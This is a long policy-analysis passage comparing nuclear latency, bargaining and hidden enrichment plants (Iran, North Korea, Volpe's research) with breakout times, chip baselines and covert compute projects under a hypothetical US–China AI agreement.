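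The definition of a dispute also varies. In January 2006 Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace, and a standard dataset lists this as a militarised dispute. Japan would not have built a nuclear weapon over it, so the incident is weak evidence on whether latency deters a serious attack. Mehta and Whitlark avoided much of this problem by looking at violent disputes, but these are rarer, so a real effect is harder to detect.

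The studies make it unlikely that latency reliably keeps a state safe. They also make it unlikely that latency usually leads to an attack, since most of the 31 countries in the dataset never had a nuclear site bombed. But a yes-or-no measure cannot show whether shortening breakout time from a year to two weeks makes a state safer or puts it in more danger, because the state gets the same score at both points. Negotiators of an AI agreement would need to know this about their own margins. Whitlark and Mehta (2019) wrote that very little is known about latency, and that is still true of this question.

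### What a dataset of AI latency would need

A dataset of AI breakout times would first have to specify a capability, because breakout time depends on what an agreement forbids. Some of the evidence needed is already public. Epoch AI publishes estimates of the compute used to train notable models, and lists large AI data centres with their chips, power supply and owners. CAISI and other organisations publish test results for models. The dataset would need rules for turning this evidence into a breakout time in months.

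| Part of the dataset | What to record | Weakness of the nuclear data that it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Each data centre, model and developer, with updates by month | Scores only for whole countries |
| Compute | Working chips, chips in storage and the largest linked cluster | Plants counted without stocks of material |
| Models and methods | Best model each party holds, and the open models anyone can use | Old technology treated as equal to new |
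| Staff | People who have recently trained large models | General resources used in place of relevant skills |
| Purpose | Evidence of restraint, such as accepting inspection | Intentions judged after the outcome is known |
| Result | A range of breakout times in months | The same score for very different states |

The result of a yes-or-no score would depend largely on the threshold chosen, though such a score would be easier to produce. Under the chip performance assumptions in MIRI's draft treaty, about 63 H100s could reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in six months. If any country with 63 such chips counted as latent, the list would be very long, but it would be much shorter if the threshold were about 63,000 chips. Estimates of how many countries had nuclear latency varied in the same way, from Nelson and Sprecher's five to as many as 69 for an analyst who counted every country with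 a civil nuclear programme.

For the timing test, a range in months would be more useful than a single yes or a single average. If detection and response together take 6 months, as in the earlier example, an estimated breakout time of 4 to 14 months means that the other parties' response might come too late. The midpoint of 9 months looks safe and would hide that risk if it were reported alone.

Researchers should also check that a party has the minimum of each essential input before estimating how quickly it could use what it has, rather than simply adding up the inputs. Better models can partly make up for fewer chips, but no number of engineers can train a large model without chips. An index that gave equal points for staff, electricity, research papers and chips could put a country with almost no chips near the top, much as Jo and Gartzke's index did with Colombia.

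**Rented compute.** A company in one country can rent chips in a second country from a firm based in a third, so it can be unclear which country to credit with the capability. Nuclear researchers have faced a milder version of this problem. *Atomic Ambiguity* counts 13 states that have had nuclear weapons, while Fuhrmann and Tkach count ten that built them. The other three are presumably Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had Soviet weapons on their territory after 1991 but not full control over them. An AI dataset should record who owns the chips, where they are, who uses them, and how quickly the host could cut the user off.

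Suppose a party rents 10,000 H100s abroad and starts a forbidden training run on them. Inspectors discover it after two months, and the host takes another month to end the service. On the same assumptions about chip performance, the party could use about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in those three months, 80 times the limit in MIRI's draft. Its score should therefore fall between that of a party with no compute and that of a party that owns the chips. The host could seize the chips for its own breakout, so its estimate should include them too, but a world total should count them only once.

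In a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers that Epoch AI published in 2025, companies owned about 80 per cent of the computing power, up from 40 per cent in 2019. Each country therefore needs two estimates: how soon its fastest company could break out alone, and how soon the government could by combining several companies' resources. Suppose a company with 40 per cent of a country's chips would need 10 months. If research speed were proportional to chips, using all the country's chips would take 4 months. Bringing the companies together and linking their systems might add 3 months, for a total of 7.

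The same Epoch AI list covered an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of global capacity, so a missing entry is weak evidence that a country has no large data centre. Fuhrmann and Tkach's rule of requiring five sources before recording an absence is worth copying. Where there are too few sources, researchers should record "unknown" instead of zero and widen the estimated range.

The number of countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants has been fairly steady since the early 1970s, so nuclear data collected once a year miss little. AI data go out of date much sooner. If methods improve threefold a year, as cited in MIRI's draft, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about 24 per cent in three months, so yearly updates would be too slow. Researchers should also keep every earlier version of the dataset. Otherwise they might revise an old estimate after learning what a party went on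 to do, which would make the dataset look more accurate than it had been.

**Validation.** Nuclear researchers can check their measures against the ten states that built weapons. No party has broken out of an AI agreement of this kind, so researchers would have to test the dataset indirectly. They could freeze it on a particular date, predict when a follower would match a test score the leader had already reached, and later check the prediction. They could also give a team a limited number of chips and an old model, and time how long it took to reproduce a newer model that the agreement still allowed. This would avoid starting the forbidden research.

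Both tests would catch a dataset that was badly wrong about ordinary progress. A breakout would be different, because a party might use nearly all its AI chips on one project and could no longer copy a leader that had stopped publishing. A dataset that predicted ordinary catch-up to within a month could therefore be wrong by much more about a breakout, so its published ranges should be wide enough to allow for that.

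## Whether tolerance rewards states that build capacity before they negotiate

The statistical studies mostly examine whether latency protects a state from attack. Latency may also help a state in negotiations. If so, tolerating it gives a government a reason to build more before talks begin, when that government expects others to accept whatever it has built or to start bargaining from there. IAEA inspectors who visited Iran's pilot enrichment plant in February 2003 found little more than 100 centrifuges, and the JCPOA let Iran keep about 6,100 in 2015.

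### How a threat to arm can win concessions

*Leveraging Latency* (Volpe 2023) examines governments that threatened to acquire nuclear weapons to win concessions from a superpower. Some succeeded, but many did not. Volpe thinks such threats work best when a state is still some way short of having a bomb, while the conventional view is that they work when it is close.

He reasons that the state must convince the other government both that it will arm if refused and that it will stop if granted a concession. A state with a research reactor and a few scientists can easily promise to stop, but other governments will offer little because they don't believe its threat to arm. Building plants makes the threat more believable. Beyond some point, though, it makes the promise to stop less believable, because a state that already has the material and the staff could take the concession and arm anyway.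 To reassure the other government, it would have to dismantle plants or open them to inspection, and it might lose more by doing so than it gains from the concession.

A little arithmetic shows why the middle can be best. Let *p* be the chance that the state arms if the other government refuses to pay, and *r* the chance that it arms even after taking the payment. If its arming would do harm worth *L*, the most that the other government should pay is

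(*p* − *r*) × *L*.

Suppose that for a state with little capacity the risk is 10 per cent without payment (*p*) and 5 per cent with it (*r*), so payment lowers the risk by 5 points. For a state with moderate capacity the figures might be 60 and 20, a reduction of 40 points, and for an advanced state 90 and 70, a reduction of 20. The advanced state is the most dangerous of the three, but the moderate one can charge twice as much. These percentages are invented, but states with moderate capacity will do best whenever *r* eventually rises faster than *p* as capacity grows.

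The best level of capacity also depends on inspection. If inspectors could cut *r* to 10 per cent for the middling state and 30 per cent for the advanced one, payment would lower the risk by 50 and 60 points respectively, and the advanced state would have the better bargaining position. Better verification makes an agreement safer, but it could also give states a reason to build more before they negotiate.

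In his 2017 article, Volpe argues that states bargain best when they can produce fissile material in enrichment or reprocessing plants. A state still trying to obtain such a plant has too little capacity to bargain well. The upper limit on useful capacity is less exact, but a state that has begun making weapons is presumably past it.

### Four states that bargained with Washington

In the 1960s, West Germany wanted a share in controlling NATO's nuclear weapons. It had promised in 1954 not to make its own, but it hesitated to repeat that promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both Washington and Moscow wanted it to sign. It never got the jointly crewed nuclear fleet that NATO had discussed, but it gained a seat on NATO's new Nuclear Planning Group, an initial treaty term of 25 years instead of an indefinite one, and a role in safeguards for Euratom, the European atomic agency. It signed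 in November 1969.

West Germany's position on the front line of the Cold War explains much of this, since the United States needed to keep it content whatever reactors it had. The United States also pressured West Germany, and the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy argued in 2015 that American threats to withdraw military protection were the main reason the country did not acquire nuclear weapons.

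**Japan** wanted the United States to return Okinawa, which American forces had occupied since 1945. According to Volpe, officials in Tokyo pressed for its return by threatening to keep Japan's civil nuclear programme unrestricted. In November 1969 President Nixon agreed to return the islands in 1972 while keeping the American bases there, and Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following February. But Nixon had good reasons to settle even if Japan's nuclear industry had not worried him. Protests were making the bases harder to run, and from 1970 either government could end the US-Japan security treaty with a year's notice.

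South Korea wanted American troops to stay. After the United States withdrew about 20,000 of them in 1970 and 1971, President Park Chung-hee's government arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials threatened to block finance for a power reactor and to reconsider the whole relationship. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976. The next year President Carter announced he would withdraw the remaining ground combat troops. He suspended the withdrawal in 1979, but mainly because new intelligence showed a larger North Korean army and Congress objected.

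North Korea asked for energy, security assurances and better relations. It had a working reactor and a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for several weapons. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, it froze the site for eight years, and the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two power reactors. The oil came, often late, but the consortium building the reactors never finished them.

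North Korea had other means of pressure besides its plutonium. The Pentagon had considered bombing Yongbyon, but North Korean artillery within range of Seoul made that very risky. American officials also thought the regime might collapse before the reactors were ready, which made them easier to promise.

South Korea and North Korea fit Volpe's range well, because South Korea failed without a plutonium plant and North Korea succeeded with one. West Germany and Japan fit less well, because both won something before their reprocessing plants opened, West Germany's pilot plant in 1971 and Japan's Tokai plant in 1977. To cover them, the range would have to include states that expected to have a plant soon, but then South Korea, which had a French contract for one, might belong in it too. Dependence on American protection could also explain why Park gave way, though West Germany and Japan depended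 on it as well. Volpe used historical programmes to find the limits of the range, so the same history supports those limits only modestly.

The underlying trade-off is more convincing than the exact range. At the Hanoi summit in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle Yongbyon in return for relief from the main United Nations sanctions. President Trump refused, partly because American intelligence knew of other enrichment sites. North Korea was armed by then, so this is no longer a case of latency, but Kim still had the problem Volpe describes, a believable threat without a believable offer to stop.

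### Iran from 2003 to 2015

Iran's programme was secret until an opposition group exposed the plant at Natanz in August 2002. Volpe therefore counts Iran among the governments that started bargaining to ward off an attack after they were discovered, rather than those that built capacity in order to bargain. A former spokesman for Iran's negotiators later described the approach as "turning threats into opportunities".

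| Date | Centrifuges | Negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| February 2003 | More than 100 installed | Inspectors visit the pilot plant |
| Spring 2005 | Enrichment suspended | Iran proposes to start with about 3,000 |
| November 2007 | About 3,000 installed | UN sanctions in force |
| November 2009 | About 8,700 installed | A proposed exchange of uranium for reactor fuel is failing |
| November 2013 | About 19,000 installed | An interim deal freezes the number |
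| July 2015 | About 6,100 permitted | The JCPOA |

In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment. In spring 2005 it proposed to start with 3,000 centrifuges, accept extra inspections and turn all the enriched uranium into fuel. The Europeans wanted no enrichment at all, and in August they offered help with civil reactors and supplies of fuel if Iran would give up enrichment. Iran rejected the offer and restarted its uranium conversion plant, then resumed enrichment in early 2006. By late 2013 it had about 19,000 centrifuges, about half of them enriching uranium.

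Critics of the delay conclude that Iran gained by building centrifuges before reaching a deal. It could not get 3,000 centrifuges accepted when it had almost none, but it kept twice that number after installing 19,000. American officials dropped their demand for zero enrichment only once it had become unrealistic. These critics argue that the Europeans should have accepted Iran's 2005 proposal, which would have been easier to verify and would have left Iran with less experience with enrichment.

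The comparison makes the 2005 proposal look slightly better than it was. Its 3,000 centrifuges were a first stage towards a much larger plant, whereas the JCPOA capped the number for ten years. Many Western officials also doubted that Iran would have kept to the first stage.

Others give more weight to sanctions. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States threatened banks that handled payments for it. Iran's oil exports fell by more than half. The following year Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get the sanctions lifted, and within six months his government accepted the freeze. Iran also agreed to remove two-thirds of its centrifuges, which is hard to explain if they were its decisive source of leverage. The sanctions had also made building capacity expensive. The US Treasury estimated in 2015 that they had cost Iran $160 billion in oil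 revenue since 2012.

The two readings explain different parts of the deal. Iran's buildup of nuclear capacity best explains why the United States accepted enrichment on Iranian soil, and sanctions best explain why Iran accepted such deep cuts. Another government could learn from this that capacity can win recognition, but that it may have to endure years of sanctions before any agreement. A state that is harder to sanction than Iran would find the example more encouraging.

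### Rules that make early building less rewarding

Negotiators can freeze capacity before they discuss final limits. The November 2013 interim deal with Iran did this, and Iran's centrifuge count did not rise during the 20 months of talks that followed. But a freeze leaves in place everything already built, and it works badly if it omits something. The October 2003 suspension did not clearly cover the plant at Isfahan that prepared uranium for enrichment. Rouhani, then Iran's chief negotiator, later said that Iran had been installing equipment there during the talks. A second agreement, in November 2004, covered the plant.

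A baseline date goes further by basing each party's allowance on what it had before talks began. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases measured most countries' cuts from their 1990 emissions, so a country could not get a larger allowance by polluting more during the negotiations.

Governments argued over such a date at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22. The United States proposed that the powers scrap battleships still under construction. It counted Japan's *Mutsu* as unfinished, but Japan insisted the ship was already in service. Japan kept it, and in compensation the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones.

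The third method is to set limits that ignore current holdings, such as an equal ceiling for everyone or a minimum breakout time. The one-year breakout standard for Iran partly did this. If that standard determined the number of centrifuges, Iran would have been allowed about 6,000 whether it had installed 10,000 or 19,000. The additional 9,000 machines would then have gained Iran little beyond a concession to offer.

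The effect can be large for AI chips. Suppose Party A has 6 million chips and Party B has 1 million, and B buys another million shortly before they sign an agreement.

| Rule | B's allowance without the purchase | B's allowance with it | What A gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of holdings at signing | 500,000 | 1 million | 3 million |
| Half of holdings a year earlier | 500,000 | 500,000 | 3 million |
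| 500,000 each | 500,000 | 500,000 | 5.5 million |

Under the first rule, B's purchase doubles its allowance. The other two rules remove that reward, but the equal ceiling requires far more of A, which would probably refuse it.

An early baseline can favour the party that is behind. Suppose the table shows each party's chips a year before signing, and that A then doubles its stock to 12 million while B reaches 1.5 million. The ratio between them rises from 6:1 to 8:1, so B would do better with the earlier date. But the date must come before anyone expected it to matter, and the earlier it is, the harder it will be to establish what each party owned. Sales records and satellite images of data centres would help, though they would reveal little about smuggled chips.

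The parties would also need a rule for unfinished data centres. A limit on chips alone would let a party keep building data centres and power lines, much as Iran fitted out Isfahan. When the agreement ended, that party could install chips within weeks without first having to build somewhere to put them.

Parties also build capacity as insurance, and none of these rules removes that motive. If talks fail, the party with more chips is better off, whatever baseline the agreement would have used. A quick temporary freeze reduces this motive more than a promise about how the final limits will treat new purchases.

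### The US–China dialogue and the race for chips

The United States and China held their first official AI dialogue of President Trump's current administration as part of trade talks in September 2026. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting major AI incidents. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two sides set 27 November for the next round.

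The published agenda contains no limits on computing power. In a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

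Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and quotes Trump's opposition to "anything to control or stifle" the technology. Even if both sides keep to the agreement, it restricts only how armed forces use AI, and each country can still build as much as it likes.

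In the same week, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the chip dispute was still open after the summit. China's Commerce Ministry said the rules violated understandings between the two leaders, but on 24 November it extended its own pause on export curbs for several critical minerals. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

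The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that chips rented overseas would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7 per cent. The United States is trying to close both routes, which were expected to supply about two-fifths of the total. In Volpe's terms, rented chips are a weak basis for a threat, much like the plant South Korea hoped to buy from France, because Washington can press the supplier to stop. A domestic chip industry would put China in a stronger position, but only much later.

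Tighter export controls also give the United States more to offer in any later negotiation over limits, even if American officials adopted them only for security reasons.

### Telling bargaining from ordinary growth

There is little public evidence that either country is buying chips or building data centres in order to bargain over AI limits. Companies have a commercial reason to do both, since they need computing power to sell AI services and develop better models. Limits on compute are not under negotiation, so nobody knows which holdings a future rule would reward.

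China's lawful purchases also suggest that it was not rushing to stockpile chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent saying that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they could license, because China was trying to develop its own. Bessent has an interest in presenting American policy as successful. Supply was also uncertain, and Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks* reports that by 17 November Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips of that generation to China. Still, a government that wanted the largest possible stock before a baseline date would probably have encouraged its companies to order every chip they could while sales were open.

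An official offer to stop building in return for a concession, as North Korea made in the 1990s, would be clearer evidence of bargaining. Idle capacity would be another sign, particularly if a government paid for chips that no customer was using. Neither would be conclusive. As Volpe recounts, State Department officials believed in June 1979 that Pakistan wanted nuclear technology partly as a bargaining chip and might stop short of a weapon if offered enough, but Pakistan went on to build one.

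The timing of a buildup can help show whether planned negotiations prompted it, if there is a baseline for comparison. Suppose a country's companies were adding 100,000 chips a month, and the figure rises to 180,000 after its government agrees to discuss limits. Over the same period, purchases by similar companies in countries outside the talks rise by half. Ordinary demand would then account for about 150,000 chips a month, leaving 30,000 to explain. Even those might come from a successful new product or fear of tighter export controls.

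The motive for building capacity matters when one government is deciding whether to trust another's offer, but it matters less for setting limits. A million chips bought to serve customers shorten breakout time as much as a million bought for leverage. A baseline date would treat both purchases alike, so it would also impose losses on companies that had never thought about an arms-control agreement. Governments may have to compensate those companies, or let them keep using the surplus chips under inspection for work the agreement allows.

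## Whether a hidden programme would be found in time

A baseline date, a ceiling or a minimum breakout time limits only the capacity that inspectors know about. When American officials said the JCPOA kept Iran a year from a weapon's worth of material, they were counting the centrifuges Iran had declared. Their figure covered breakout at declared plants but not sneakout at a hidden one. Iran had at first kept both of its main enrichment plants secret, so whether it would use a declared plant or a hidden one was a serious question.

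### Which route Iran would take

In November 2007 the American intelligence agencies judged, with moderate confidence, that Iran would probably make highly enriched uranium for a weapon at hidden sites. At a declared plant, inspectors would soon notice such production, and an air force would already know where to strike. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate in March 2013 that Iran could not divert inspected material and turn it into enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb before someone found out.

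Others expected that if Iran ever decided to build a nuclear weapon, it would use its declared plants, which already had working centrifuges, experienced operators and enriched uranium. A hidden plant would take years to build, and foreign agencies had already caught Iran building one. But the JCPOA made a hidden plant relatively more attractive by lengthening the route through the declared plants to about a year.

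A breakout time based on declared plants is a poor guide to that second route, because the time a hidden plant would need doesn't depend on how many centrifuges are running at Natanz. Suppose Iran had a hidden plant with 3,000 IR-1 centrifuges, each doing between 0.75 and 1 separative work unit a year. Starting from natural uranium, it would need 20 to 27 months to do the 5,000 units of work for one weapon. Starting from low-enriched uranium, it would need to do at most 1,500 units, which would take six to eight months.

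Warning time differs from both figures because it starts only when other governments discover the hidden plant. If they found it five months into a six-month run, they would have one month to respond, even if the declared plants were still a year away from producing enough material.

### What outsiders found at Natanz and Fordow

The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, revealed the site at Natanz at a press conference in Washington in August 2002. It called the site a fuel factory, and that December American analysts using satellite images publicly identified it as an enrichment plant. In February 2003 inspectors saw about a hundred centrifuges there, the start of a pilot plant for about 1,000. Next to it, Iran was building underground halls for more than 50,000.

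Iran argued that it had broken no rule by staying silent. Under the reporting rules it then followed, it did not have to describe a new plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. That same month, it accepted a stricter rule that required it to report a plant as soon as it decided to build one. But Iran had already broken its safeguards agreement at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran where it tested centrifuges with undeclared uranium between 1999 and 2002 without the IAEA noticing.

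On 25 September 2009, the leaders of the United States, France and Britain announced that Iran had been secretly building a second enrichment plant at Fordow, near the city of Qom. Their intelligence agencies had been watching the site for some time. Iran had disclosed the plant in a letter to the IAEA four days earlier, possibly because it had learned that the site had been discovered. Inspectors who visited in October found construction well advanced, with space for about 3,000 centrifuges but none installed. Iran planned to open the plant in 2011. It said it had suspended the stricter reporting rule in 2007, but the IAEA did not accept that Iran could do so alone.

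In both cases other governments learned of the plant before it could make material for a weapon, and at Fordow they had roughly two years to spare. This is good evidence that large hidden plants are hard to keep secret, but it doesn't give a success rate, because a plant that nobody found would not be on the list. The discoveries came from exiles and intelligence agencies, and inspectors then confirmed what the sites were, so an agreement that relied on inspectors alone might have missed both.

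### Following uranium and centrifuge parts

A hidden enrichment plant needs uranium and centrifuges, so the JCPOA's monitoring covered the supply of both. The IAEA could monitor uranium concentrate from Iran's mills for 25 years and the production of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows for 20. These terms were much longer than the ten-year cap on centrifuges because the risk of a secret plant would outlast the cap. An approved channel for nuclear purchases covered equipment from abroad for ten years.

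Defenders of the deal argued that Iran would now have to hide a whole chain of activities instead of a single building. Suppose a secret programme needed its own source of uranium, conversion plant, centrifuge workshop and enrichment plant, and each had an 80 per cent chance of going unnoticed for a year. If these chances were independent, all four would go unnoticed with a probability of

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41.

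Over two years the figure would fall to 17 per cent. The sites' chances of staying secret are probably not independent, since a government that hides one site well is likely to hide others well, so the programme's overall chance would be somewhat higher. The argument also depends on inspectors knowing what Iran had before the counting began, so monitoring has to cover past production as well as new parts.

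Iran ended this monitoring in February 2021, nearly three years after the United States left the deal, and removed the remaining JCPOA cameras in June 2022. The IAEA later said it could no longer reconstruct a continuous record of Iran's production of centrifuges and their parts. Inspectors could still make estimates based on the declared plants, but they had much less evidence that those plants held all of Iran's machines.

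### The argument over 24 days

Inspectors also need access to places that a government has not declared. The Additional Protocol normally calls for access within 24 hours but sets no deadline for settling a refusal. The JCPOA added a 24-day deadline.

Critics, including the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu, thought this gave Iran far too much time. They pointed out that the 24 days began only with a formal request, after the IAEA had explained its concerns and asked Iran for clarification, and that these earlier steps had no deadline. If Iran still refused, the deal's dispute process could take another 35 days, and the UN Security Council would then have 30 more before sanctions returned, for a total of 89 days from the formal request.

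Defenders replied that uranium leaves traces that last much longer than 24 days, and Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz was confident that inspectors would still find them. Evidence from Kalaye Electric supported his argument. In 2003, inspectors waited about half a year before they could take samples there, and they still found particles of enriched uranium. Defenders added that satellites would monitor any suspected site while the parties argued.

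Critics had a better example in Parchin, a military base where the IAEA suspected that Iran had tested explosives for a weapon. The agency asked for access in early 2012 and got it in September 2015. Its samples contained two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to support a conclusion. Some weapons research uses no uranium, so sampling may find no trace of it.

The defenders were probably right about enrichment plants, which are large and handle uranium gas, while the critics were probably right about small-scale research on the weapon itself. Enrichment matters more for the timing test, since a state cannot build a weapon without fissile material. But the 89-day process would take about half of the six months that the hidden plant in the earlier example might need. It would be fast enough only if inspectors had a reason to ask in the first three months, which again depends on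 how soon someone notices.

### The plant at Isfahan

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iran responded by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning and the visit never took place.

As of November 2026 the inspectors had still not visited the plant. According to a confidential IAEA report described in The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, the agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran told the agency that talks on restarting inspections could not resume while the American president was threatening further attacks on Iranian nuclear sites. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first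 time in 20 years.

Iran declared the plant at Isfahan, but inspectors know no more about its contents than they would about a hidden plant's. It may be an empty hall. The uncertainty is serious because the IAEA has also lost track of most of Iran's enriched uranium, including about 440 kg at 60 per cent. A plant much smaller than Fordow could enrich that material to weapons grade.

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. A breakout time calculated from those plants would now be very long but of little use, because it leaves out the plant that most worries inspectors. The attacks also gave Iran a reason to keep inspectors away from the places where they could have reduced the uncertainty.

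### Tracing chips from the factory

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026, treats AI chips much as the JCPOA treated centrifuge parts. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of its text, summarises the method in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and move them into licensed data centres that each side could audit. New production is easier to control than existing chips because so few factories make advanced chips. Customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would help to locate the chips already sold. Alexander says the team expects to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

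That would be a large improvement on what outsiders can do with public information. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, finds that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. It suggests that much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips, or 5 per cent, unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also does not show where it is or what it is doing. Governments with powers to demand records and inspect sites could do better, but Plan A requires them to account for about two-thirds of the chips that would otherwise be missing.

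Searching for the data centres themselves is the second line of defence. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and the world has only about 500 data centres with a capacity above 10 megawatts. Electricity records can therefore narrow the search for a large site. Baker and colleagues suggest using satellite images and documents from companies that equip data centres, and checking declared buildings against their plans, as the IAEA already does at nuclear plants. *How to Catch a GPU* also recommends programmes for whistleblowers. It says a hidden site with 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal but could not be ruled out with full confidence.

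Plan A aims to monitor about 99 per cent of the world's AI compute within roughly three years. The critic Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that this could be ready in time. He points out that, on the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems do not exist and essential work on physical inspection has not started or is behind schedule. Chip accounting can begin with sales records before the monitoring devices are ready, but each year of delay adds chips whose movements someone will later have to reconstruct.

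### How far a hidden project could get

Plan A's supplement on covert projects estimates how much compute China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, if China began a year before the deal and the United States carried out its side competently. A passage that a reader quotes in the discussion of AI Futures Project's *Plan A* puts this at between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute, with 80 per cent confidence. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses the computing power of different chips as a number of H100s. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by one of the scenario's authors, gives the median as roughly 0.5 per cent of the world's compute. Alexander's 1.5 per cent is close to the upper end of the range.

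The scenario's own hidden Chinese project is smaller, with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. That is 0.25 per cent of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029, half of which are used for AI research.

The team expects such a small project to be very slow. Its best guess is that cutting compute tenfold makes progress towards superintelligence six times slower, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8 times. Alexander reports that a project with 1.5 per cent of the world's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

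That range leaves room for a much shorter delay. Suppose the leading company could finish the remaining research in 4 months with all its chips, and a hidden project has a hundredth as many. If each tenfold cut has the same effect, the hidden project would take

4 × 6 × 6 = 144 months,

or 12 years. With a factor of 3.5 it would take about 4 years, and with a factor of 8 more than 21. Plan A delays superintelligence until 2040, about ten years after the deal begins. A 12-year project would be too late to overtake it, but a 4-year project would not, unless someone found it first. According to the team, most of the uncertainty in this factor comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now.

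A hidden project would also benefit from other people's ideas. Plan A would make training methods public so that outsiders could judge whether systems were safe. The co-author estimates that a hidden project could use 38 per cent of the progress made elsewhere under this policy, compared with 7 per cent if researchers worked in near-total isolation. He accepts this drawback because he thinks governments can guard chips much more easily than algorithms.

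The scenario gives China's hidden project a less than 10 per cent chance of both staying undetected and moving fast enough. The co-author's overall estimate is higher, at about 20 per cent, because it includes cases where a project was only on course to overtake the deal and forced the others to react. AI Futures Project says that many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it still has "substantial uncertainty" about them. Both percentages are judgements informed by a model, and there is no historical record to base them on, as there is for secret nuclear plants.

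A government might attempt a hidden programme even if it had a low chance of success. One reader of the scenario objected that China would benefit from the agreement slowing American progress even if its own hidden project failed. That is true only if the agreement survives the project's discovery, so the objection is strongest where other governments would be slow to respond.

### Why hidden chips matter less when declared chips are plentiful

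Plan A lets both countries keep building declared data centres, so any fixed stock of hidden chips matters less. One of its authors said in a discussion of the scenario that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would give little advantage. He thought it might matter if governments had instead dismantled the chip industry and stopped AI research, because the project could then slowly approach superintelligence while nobody else made progress. A reader replied that chips wear out after about five years and that countries serious enough to destroy their own industry would probably find and bomb such a project. The author did not think the answer was obvious either way.

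However, inspection becomes harder as declared compute grows. To rule out a hidden stock of 500,000 chips, inspectors must account for 97.5 per cent of all chips if the world total is 20 million, and 99.75 per cent if it is 200 million.

A large stock of declared chips also makes open breakout faster. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal collapsed, these chips could produce a much faster race than if there had been no deal. Plan A's remedy is to put American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could easily destroy them. The chips would also need regular permission from the rival country to keep working. Forethought objects that this remedy depends on detecting violations quickly and reliably. Plan A in effect increases the danger from breakout to reduce the danger from sneakout, which is reasonable only if the shutdown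 measures work.

### The same hidden chips in two countries' hands

In the earlier example, Party A could break out in 3 months and Party B in 18. Suppose A has 6 million declared chips and B has 1 million, and each also has 500,000 that inspectors have missed. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in compute makes research six times slower. The table applies that estimate to a project that uses only the hidden chips.

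| | Party A, the leader | Party B, the follower |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden chips compared with declared ones | 8 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Breakout time with declared chips | 3 months | 18 months |
| Response to open breakout takes effect | Month 6, too late | Month 6, in time |
| Time needed with hidden chips alone | About 21 months | About 31 months |
| Latest discovery that leaves 4 months to respond | About month 17 | About month 27 |

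Hidden chips are more useful to B than to A. B cannot win by breaking out openly, so a secret project is its only promising route. A has little use for one because it can break out openly before B responds. Inspectors with limited resources should therefore focus on monitoring declared data centres in A and searching for undeclared ones in B.

That changes if the agreement closes A's open route, for instance by putting its chips where B can disable them. Hidden chips would then be A's fastest way to break out, and because A has better models and staff, it would break out ten months sooner than B could with the same chips. Inspectors would have to find A's project earlier. The United States would probably resist a search of its territory as thorough as the one it wanted in China, even though a hidden American project would leave less time to respond.

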